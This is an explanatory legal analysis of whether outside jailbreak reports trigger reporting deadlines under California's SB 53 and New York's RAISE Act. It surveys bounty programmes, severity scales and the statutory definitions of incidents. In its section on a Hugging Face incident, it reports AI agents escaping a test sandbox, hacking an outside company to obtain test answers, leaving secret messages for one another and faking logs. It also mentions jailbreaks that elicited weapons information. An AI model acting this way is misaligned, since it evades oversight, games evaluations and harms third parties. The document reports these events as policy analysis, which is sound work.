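# When an outside jailbreak report starts a developer's reporting deadline under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

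## What the two laws require and how jailbreak reports reach developers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Both require the companies that build these models to report any "critical safety incident" to a state office within a fixed time. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators wrote the reporting rules with grave events in mind, such as deaths or a model escaping its developer's control. Outsiders usually send developers less serious and less certain reports, which claim that someone has found a way around a model's safeguards, usually called a "jailbreak". Neither law's definitions or reporting section contains that word.

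Suppose a university researcher emails a developer at 9 a.m. on a Monday to report a jailbreak. The developer's newest model is supposed to refuse any request for help with a biological weapon, but the researcher says it will help if the user approaches it in a certain way, and attaches a transcript. As far as the researcher knows, nobody has used the method to hurt anyone. What must the developer tell California or New York, and by when?

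### What a jailbreak is

Developers protect a model in layers. Anthropic trains its Claude models to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look harmful, and analyses usage afterwards for patterns of misuse. A jailbreak, or safeguard bypass, is an input or method that gets past these layers, so the model gives help it should have refused.

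Jailbreaks vary greatly in what they unlock, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) roughly classifies them. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune, and expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, many of them minor. The researcher's email could be about any of these, and the person who opens it may not be able to tell which.

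There is also no agreed way to grade a jailbreak's severity once someone has reviewed the report. Anthropic has been drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in the summer of 2026. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily an attacker could obtain it. One worked example involves a hypothetical jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak counts as serious at that date, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same output from the same model scores 0 today because every scanner detects it. Grading a jailbreak therefore requires knowing what else was available to an attacker at the time, as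 well as reading the transcript. The draft covers only cyberattacks, so there is not even a provisional scale for the researcher's weapons claim.

### How outside reports arrive

The email in the example is a direct report, in which a named person writes to the developer and offers evidence. Both laws guarantee at least a minimal channel for such reports by requiring a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, and to include in it a way for a natural person to communicate with the company. Neither law requires anyone at the company to read safety messages within a given time, or requires the contact route to be suitable for them.

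Some developers have gone further than that minimum. In the 7 May 2026 version of its public bounty programme policy, Anthropic gives a separate email address for jailbreaks and other safety problems and asks for enough detail to replicate the issue. It also promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days, but it does so in a passage about security vulnerabilities, and it is unclear whether the promise covers the jailbreak address. Even if it does, a message sent on a Friday evening could wait until Wednesday for an acknowledgement, longer than New York's entire ordinary reporting period.

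The big public bug bounty programmes, which offer to pay outsiders who find flaws, mostly exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. OpenAI's public safety programme, described in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026), covers safety problems that are not conventional security holes. These include text planted by an attacker that hijacks a user's AI agent (if it works at least half the time), leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways of evading account bans. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may consider a flaw case by case if it opens a direct path to user harm and has a discrete fix.

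Google's AI bug bounty programme, launched in October 2025, similarly pays nothing for jailbreaks, prompt injections or alignment issues, though Google still encourages researchers to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. For eligible reports, the base reward is up to $20,000, or up to $30,000 with multipliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

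Developers do pay for jailbreaks in narrower, often private programmes, several of which test the kind of weapons safeguards in the example. In 2025 Anthropic offered people it had worked with before up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased system, and was interested in those involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first entrant to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions from a clean chat without setting off moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI turned this into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000 (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*). Anthropic's newest channel takes reports of potential cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model through HackerOne, a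 platform that runs bounty programmes for many companies.

A bounty submission of this kind is much easier to judge than an unsolicited email. The developer wrote the test in advance, so it knows what a success means and can rerun it. The submission also comes from sanctioned testing, in which nobody is trying to build a weapon. Before submitting the transcript for a bounty, the researcher in the example would have to apply to OpenAI's programme, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. That agreement matters for reporting because the developer may then be the only organisation that knows about the flaw.

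Other claims reach the developer with little or no proof, such as a boast on social media, an anonymous tip, or a screenshot with the important part missing. Often the developer has nobody to write back to. Developers dispute some of these claims outright. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic did so when a pseudonymous researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026. An unproved claim can still be true, and a public one may reach attackers as quickly as it reaches the developer.

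Some real cases don't fit these descriptions. In the most consequential jailbreak report so far, which concerned the same model, the US government acted before the developer did. Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also covered the restriction.

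The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. By then Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and judged that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It held the same view after about two more weeks of work with the government and Amazon. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

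These are Anthropic's findings about its own product, and it had good reason to want the models back on sale. The report came from competent people with real evidence and led to the models being offline for more than two weeks, yet by Anthropic's account it exposed no dangerous capability. Anthropic mentions no filing with California in its account of these events, but that is weak evidence that it made none, since California exempts incident reports from its public records law and an outsider would not see one.

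Anthropic afterwards promised to set up a team to monitor its main jailbreak submission channels around the clock, and to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when someone identifies a significant jailbreak. The commitment to notify is voluntary and sets no deadline in hours, but it covers jailbreaks themselves, while the duties in the two state laws cover incidents.

### Who must report, and to whom

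Both states require reports from "frontier developers", meaning people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company can therefore be a frontier developer before it has released anything. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and New York copied the definition. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation nonprofit METR, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples of developers under California and EU safety rules.

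Both laws also define a "large frontier developer" as one whose annual gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. All frontier developers must report these incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so.

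The two laws have some minor differences. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, which hardly limits its coverage of chatbots on general sale. It also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they are doing academic research on AI models. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* points out that SB 53 has neither provision. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, while the RAISE Act omits this language. Neither law puts any duty on the researcher who finds the flaw.

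California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Its page on SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal that developers and members of the public can use. New York's reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. That office may also make rules under the Act, so New York's requirements could become more detailed than the statute. Each state's office may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and developers could then comply by following the federal rule.

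Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December, after negotiating changes that the legislature still had to enact. A second bill, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it with a new one, much of it taken word for word from SB 53. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 may therefore include provisions that will never take effect.

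### The reporting periods

| Law | Time allowed | Counted from | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 15 days | The developer discovering the incident | Cal OES |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 72 hours | A determination that an incident has occurred, or learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has | The DFS office |
| Both | 24 hours | The developer discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency |

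New York's ordinary reporting period is 72 hours, a fifth of the 15 days that California allows, under the current reporting section of the state's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). People often assume the two periods are the same because the laws have matching definitions and the same 24-hour rule, and because the 2026 amendment is often described as bringing New York into line with California. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists the shorter period among the Act's marked departures from SB 53. Kodama and Chen also note the difference, but their table gives only California's periods because the laws are otherwise so alike, so a reader who consulted only the table would get the wrong period for New York.

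The two laws also start the deadline at different points, which may matter more for outside reports than the deadline's length. California's starts with the developer "discovering" the incident, a word that SB 53's list of definitions does not include. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger does not require the developer to have reached its own conclusion. Gluck summarises New York's rule as a "reasonable belief" standard, which is fair shorthand for this second, stricter trigger.

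If the Monday email describes a real incident and its arrival starts both periods, New York's report is due at nine on Thursday morning and California's on the Tuesday of the third week. Neither reporting section limits its period to working days. If the periods start only after the developer has reproduced the result and reached a conclusion, and that takes ten days, both deadlines fall ten days later. If the email does not describe an incident, no report is due.

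### What a report must contain

Developers must supply the same four facts in both states:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it meets the law's definition;
- a brief, plain statement of what happened;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning use inside the developer's own organisation.

These requirements are light, and a developer that learns more later may file an amended report, so it need not finish investigating before it files. Still, a report of a flaw does not fit them well. The researcher's email would help a lot with the plain statement but less with the date, since a weakness may have existed from the day the model went on sale and it is not obvious that anything "occurred" on a particular day. The reasons are the hardest part, because the developer has to match what it has learned to one of the four kinds of event that both laws list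 as incidents. Three of these involve harm that has already happened, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its own developer. A transcript of a model answering a question it should have refused does not, on its face, show either.

Whether the developer in the example must report therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether a bypass of a model's safeguards counts as an incident, since the definitions seem to describe something else. If it does, the second is whether the developer knows of the incident when an outsider's message arrives or only after someone at the company has confirmed that the message is true.

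## The view that a jailbreak report alone starts no deadline

On the narrowest reading of the two laws, the researcher's Monday email starts no deadline, because a jailbreak that nobody has exploited is not one of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report. This holds however convincing the transcript is and however soon the company reproduces the jailbreak. Reproducing it confirms a weakness in the product, possibly a serious one, but neither law requires developers to report weaknesses.

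If this view is right, the question of when the developer "knows" doesn't arise for most jailbreak reports. The argument for it depends almost entirely on the statutes' wording. California's definitions, as the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces them, are nearly identical to New York's in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*.

New York's definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" match California's word for word, except that New York writes out "fifty", drops the numerals that California puts after "one billion dollars", and numbers and punctuates its lists differently. New York also defines four extra terms ("person", "department", "superintendent" and "office"), none of which affects what counts as an incident. Public.Law checked the New York text on 14 November 2026, and the same wording appears in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend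 the general business law* (2026), the January bill to replace the original Act. An argument that works in one state should therefore work in the other, unless their regulators read the same words differently.

### The four kinds of incident

The weights part of the definition covers unauthorised access to, changes to, or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Someone who jailbreaks a model sends it inputs, as any customer does, and gets no access to the weights. Because this part also requires an injury, even the theft of a company's best model would not be reportable under this part until someone got hurt as a result.

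The harm part is shorter and harder to apply. It covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and "catastrophic risk" has a long definition of its own. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it, will contribute materially to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property losses exceed $1 billion. The outcome must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

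- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The harm part covers only harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A working jailbreak for weapons questions may well add to a catastrophic risk, but the Monday transcript shows only a model answering a researcher who has no intention of using the answer.

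The loss-of-control part applies when loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. Neither law defines "loss of control", and the phrase arguably covers a jailbreak, since a jailbroken model is doing what its developer trained it not to do. OpenAI's John Lindsay described a different approach to California legislators on 10 August 2026, in a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said the company considers several factors, including whether a model is directed towards the objective it was given and whether humans could contain its actions. By those factors, a jailbroken chatbot is still under control, though the wrong person controls it. An unexploited jailbreak falls outside this part on either reading, because nobody has been injured.

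The deception part is the only one that requires no harm. It covers a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. In a typical jailbreak, the user deceives the model, perhaps by claiming a legitimate need for the answer. The developer's controls have failed, but the model has not deceived the developer.

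The narrow view is harder to defend when a user gets the model to disguise its answer so that the developer's classifiers overlook it, because the model is then arguably using a deceptive technique against its developer's monitoring. The definition does not require the model to act on its own initiative. Defenders of the narrow view can reply that a model following a user's instructions is only the user's instrument, and that legislators were thinking of models that turn against their developers. That reply is sensible, but it relies on the law's purpose, while the rest of the view relies on its wording. The developer would still have to decide whether the bypass demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which a universal jailbreak for weapons questions might do but a minor jailbreak would not.

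### A broader definition for whistleblowers

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets out a separate, broader definition of "critical safety incident" for that purpose. It has the same four parts, but it applies to "foundation models", a class of general-purpose models with no computing threshold, and its part on model weights covers damage to or loss of property as well as death and injury.

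Suppose someone steals a model's weights and the theft leads to property losses but no injuries. That is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but the weights part of the reporting definition doesn't require the developer to report it to Cal OES. A company that trains its staff on one definition could easily apply it to the wrong duty.

A September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis helps explain the difference in the models covered. It lists the exclusion of models below the computing threshold among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told legislators that the whistleblower protections would still apply to smaller models, according to a CalMatters hearing transcript. The reason only the Labor Code version mentions property is less clear. Even the broader definition does not mention safeguard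 bypasses, which supports the narrow view.

New York's legislative findings give the other side slightly more support, but they are a weak basis for requiring reports of something the definition of a critical safety incident leaves out. They describe timely incident reporting as essential so that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a serious jailbreak is an emerging risk in the ordinary sense. However, this finding concerns the reporting of critical safety incidents and does not add a fifth kind of incident to the definition. It could help a court choose between two plausible meanings of a word in the definition, such as "materialization".

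In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make sure their internal processes can distinguish a "technical bug" from a critical safety incident in time to meet New York's 72-hour deadline. A dangerous jailbreak doesn't fit comfortably into either category, because it is more serious than most bugs but, on the narrow view, is still not an incident.

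### Five cases

| Case | Reportable? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A working bypass that no one has exploited | No | There is no harm, and the model has not deceived its developer |
| A bypass that yields publicly available information | No | The same, and the information does not count towards catastrophic risk |
| A bypass used in an attack that seriously injures 60 people | Yes, if the model's role is of a listed kind | The harm part |
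| A bypass used in an attack that injures three people | Unclear | Whether the harm must itself reach catastrophic scale, and what "loss of control" means |
| An outsider's report that a deployed model is deceiving its developer | Possibly, even with no injury | The deception part |

The answer for the unexploited bypass assumes an ordinary jailbreak, without the disguised answers described above.

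The definition of catastrophic risk expressly excludes risks from information that is already publicly available, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic argued that the Fable 5 vulnerabilities were already publicly known and that weaker models could also find them. The first argument would help under this exclusion, but the second would not, because the weaker models are also foundation models.

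The phrase "substantially similar form" is open to dispute. A witness from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the August hearing that public information about infrastructure can help an attacker, and that AI makes it much easier to combine that information into a fairly sophisticated plan. If every fact in a model's answer is public but nobody has published the plan, a developer could claim the exclusion and a regulator could reasonably disagree. The exclusion also applies only to catastrophic risk, so it limits the harm and deception parts but has no effect on a loss of control that injures someone.

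The attack that seriously injures 60 people is the easy case if the attacker used a chemical weapon and the jailbroken model gave expert-level help that was not otherwise available. More than 50 people have then been seriously injured in one incident of a listed kind, so the risk has materialised and harm has resulted. The reportable event is the attack, and the jailbreak report matters as evidence that the model contributed to it.

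If the attacker used conventional explosives instead, the model's advice would not fall within the weapons item on the list, however many people were hurt. The list also covers cyberattacks only when they have no meaningful human oversight, and a person who jailbreaks a model to attack a hospital may well be directing it. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the August hearing about a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in an espionage campaign against 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. Neither law specifies whether the remaining 10 to 20% amounts to meaningful human oversight. Because jailbreaks are usually carried out by a person, this condition could exclude many of the cyberattacks they make possible.

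The law is ambiguous about the attack that injures three people. Suppose the attacker intended the chemical weapon for a crowd, but it mostly failed. On one reading, the law defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome, more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in losses, and the risk has not materialised until that outcome occurs, so three injuries are not enough. Arnold and Llerena (2026) seem to read the law this way in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the legal research group LawAI. They describe the three harm-based kinds of incident as requiring actual harm, ranging from bodily injury up to the catastrophic figures.

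The other reading relies on the words "harm resulting from", which separate the materialisation of a risk from the harm it causes and set no minimum for that harm. A risk that a model would help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack arguably materialised when it helped someone attempt one, and the three injuries resulted from that. This reading also avoids the odd result of requiring much greater harm here than under the weights and loss-of-control parts, where a single injury is enough. An argument against it is that legislators used the phrase "death or bodily injury" in both of those parts and could have used it here.

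The outcome-based reading is more natural, but a developer would be unwise to rely heavily on it. The same attack could also be reportable under the loss-of-control part, which has no minimum number of victims. If a jailbroken model counts as out of control, three injuries would be enough. The report is short, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

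The narrow view no longer protects a developer when the report is about a deceptive model. Suppose a business customer notices a deployed AI agent falsifying records that its developer uses to monitor it. The report may describe a critical safety incident even though nobody has been hurt and there was no jailbreak. The developer would need to ask how the outsider came across the behaviour. The exclusion refers to "an evaluation" without saying that the developer must run it, so it may cover deception that an outside researcher designed a test to provoke. It would not cover the same behaviour if a customer saw it during ordinary work. The developer would also need to judge whether the behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

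### The Hugging Face incident

The nearest thing to an official precedent is an incident much more dramatic than a jailbreak report. In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to OpenAI (2026). To measure the models' full ability, the company had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers that protect its public products. The models were working as agents, carrying out long series of actions by themselves, in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate. They reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

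The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the briefing paper for the August hearing. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. OpenAI says its security team also found the unusual activity internally, but acknowledges that Hugging Face had already begun containment when the two companies' teams made contact.

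A monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

SB 53 was in force throughout, but the RAISE Act was not. At the hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, Cal OES's deputy director of homeland security, whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow replied that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. Anthropic had by then disclosed three cases in which its own models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. Snow had said earlier in the hearing that the companies' disclosures were voluntary and not required by existing legislation.

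Snow did not say which threshold OpenAI had not met. Bauer-Kahan then listed several, including computing power, spending, death or injury to 50 people, and a billion dollars in damage. Snow said only that the agency was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators on any needed changes. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the law.

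Neither explanation mentions deception. The Assembly's briefing paper also omits it, describing the duty as reporting incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Much of the discussion was therefore based on the assumption that only harm could make an incident reportable. That assumption is wrong under the statute, even if Cal OES reached the right result.

### Whether the deception part covered it

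Before the hearing, Arnold and Llerena took the deception part seriously and found each of its requirements uncertain. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by bypassing its restrictions and trying to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents might also have been trying to solve the task by any available means, and the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

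In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR and Redwood Research published a report on the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had allowed the two nonprofits to investigate. Mission Local writes that, according to METR, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly plain example of deceiving whoever relies on it for monitoring, so the case for deception is stronger now than when Cal OES gave its answer.

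SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the use of deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, so Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion. KQED writes that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but this describes the exclusion more broadly than the text does.

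Arnold and Llerena make a stronger argument than KQED. "Designed to elicit" refers to what the test was for, and OpenAI did not design it to see whether its models would falsify records or attack an uninvolved company. A broader reading would also let a developer avoid reporting almost any deception that came to light during testing, whatever the test was about. KQED's reading still has some basis. OpenAI says that the evaluation prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation through complex attack paths. A model told to find ways through defences might be expected to try to get through the defences around it, so someone could say that the test elicited the subversion of controls.

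The remaining requirement is materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. The incident caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, which they consider far from mass casualties or a billion dollars in losses. They also point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions, so such an improvement cannot be enough by itself to meet the requirement.

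A good answer is that the definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the Hugging Face incident involved both. The deception part requires conduct that "demonstrates" increased risk, not conduct that causes catastrophic harm. Snow called the recent incidents the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously compromising the live systems of uninvolved parties, and OpenAI called its own incident "unprecedented". It is hard to describe an event that way and also treat it as showing nothing new about the risk. Still, a regulator could accept all this and decide that the route from this break-in to a catastrophe was too speculative.

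The incident was therefore a serious candidate for reporting under the deception part, and Cal OES has not publicly explained why it did not qualify. The agency may have considered the question privately, but an oral answer at a hearing and one sentence from a spokesperson are weak authority.

They still help a developer that has received an ordinary jailbreak report. If Cal OES saw no duty to report when autonomous agents had broken into another company, it is unlikely to demand a report about a bypass that nobody has used. They do not help with a report of a deceptive model, because the agency left that issue unexplained. California's reading of the shared definition also does not bind New York's DFS office.

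California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI on other grounds. The suit, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges at least 80 undisclosed loss-of-control incidents and claims public nuisance and unfair competition, according to Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) differs slightly, reporting that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times and disclosed 27 incidents. Neither the nuisance claim nor the unfair competition claim depends on SB 53's four-part definition. The state can call an event a loss of control in a nuisance suit without showing that anyone was injured, but the loss-of-control part of the definition requires an injury.

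Many of the law's critics accept that its reporting duty is narrow. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that SB 53 seemed to leave "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. Arnold and Llerena call most incident reporting laws too narrow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among the things California still needs to do. These critics mainly object to where the legislature set the threshold, but a developer that receives a jailbreak report has to apply the threshold as it stands.

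## The view that serious safeguard failures should be reportable before harm

Suppose the developer in the example spends a week checking the researcher's email and confirms all of it. Its newest model will give expert help with a biological weapon to anyone who knows the jailbreak, but the company finds no sign of misuse. On the narrow view, the company still has nothing to report. Some of the people behind these laws wanted a broader reporting requirement, so that a state would hear about a failure this serious in time to prevent harm.

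State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and also SB 1047, a more demanding bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's lower house. The advocacy group Encode co-sponsored SB 53, and Nathan Calvin was its general counsel during the debate over the bill. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to make the law stricter. These people and groups want different things, and most of the changes under discussion would not cover the researcher's jailbreak either.

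### The case for reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't. Regulators in several industries collect reports of near misses because they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. The case for collecting such reports is even stronger for the most powerful AI models. SB 53 focuses mainly on events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and a state shouldn't wait for such events to happen before learning about them.

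The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, made this argument in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a hearing that July, quotes the passage. In other fields, the group wrote, government monitoring produces reports of "medical complications, equipment malfunctions, near misses, and other unforeseen hazards". The group thought pooling such reports would narrow the gap between what companies know and what the government knows, and it recommended mandatory reporting by developers alongside voluntary reporting by users.

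Newsom's veto message also supports this view. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but also that regulation must rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. A reporting system that records only deaths and injuries will produce little of that evidence in time to be useful.

Legislators had an example of a jailbreak in the committee's July analysis. To illustrate the biological risk, the analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got past the safeguards of various chatbots. Within an hour, the students had identified four potential pandemic pathogens, and the chatbots had explained in detail how someone might make them. The exercise hurt nobody, so under the narrow view, a frontier developer that learned of the same exercise today would not have to report it to the state.

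SB 53's stated purposes fit the broader view better than its definitions do. One of the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is that incident reporting lets the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". In both July and September, the committee described the aim as a system in which potential harms are "identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes". By September, however, amendments had limited most of the definition of an incident to events that had already hurt someone.

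Experience in aviation, the usual example, is good evidence that near-miss reports are worth having. NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Commercial flying has become extremely safe, though for many reasons besides this one. Because the system is voluntary and protects the people who use it, it is weaker evidence for the compulsory duty, backed by fines, that these bills proposed.

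Car safety is a closer comparison. Under the federal defect-reporting rule, 49 CFR Part 573, a carmaker must notify the road safety regulator within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, whether or not the defect has injured anyone. A jailbreak resembles a car defect more than a near miss between aircraft, because the weakness exists before anyone finds it. But a carmaker can usually say what a faulty brake will do, while a developer often can't say how much a jailbreak would help someone who wanted to build a weapon.

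### The broader definitions that legislators dropped

Legislators in both states have already passed or tried to pass laws that required reports before harm. The table shows how each version would treat the confirmed weapons bypass.

| Text | What it made reportable besides actual catastrophe | Is the confirmed bypass reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, including a critical failure of controls | Probably |
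| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Events that give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including a critical failure of controls | Very probably |
| SB 53 as of 8 July 2025 | Any unauthorised access to model weights; deception of the developer; loss of control that causes injury or financial damage | No |
| SB 53 with the changes agreed in July 2025 | The same, plus a model's first crossing of certain capability thresholds | Only if it reveals a crossing |
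| SB 53 as amended in September 2025 and signed | Weights access or loss of control that causes injury; deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
| RAISE Act as replaced in March 2026 | The same as SB 53 | No |

SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Its enrolled text defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for the disasters it aimed to prevent. The increase had to come about in one of four ways, which included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*.

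New York borrowed this approach in the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025, which National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) summarises. A "safety incident" was either a known case of critical harm or one of four other events, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The four were:

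- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- theft, malicious use, escape or similar misadventures involving the model's weights;
- the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of the model.

Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through the same four kinds of weapons or through certain crimes that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention.

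Refusals and classifiers are technical controls in the ordinary sense, and a bypass that unlocks help with a biological weapon is about as critical a failure as they can have. It would have been hard for a developer to argue that legislators had only computer security in mind. The text's one example, controls that limit the ability to modify a model, sounds more like computer security than a chatbot's refusals, but the text covered "any" technical controls and introduced the example with "including".

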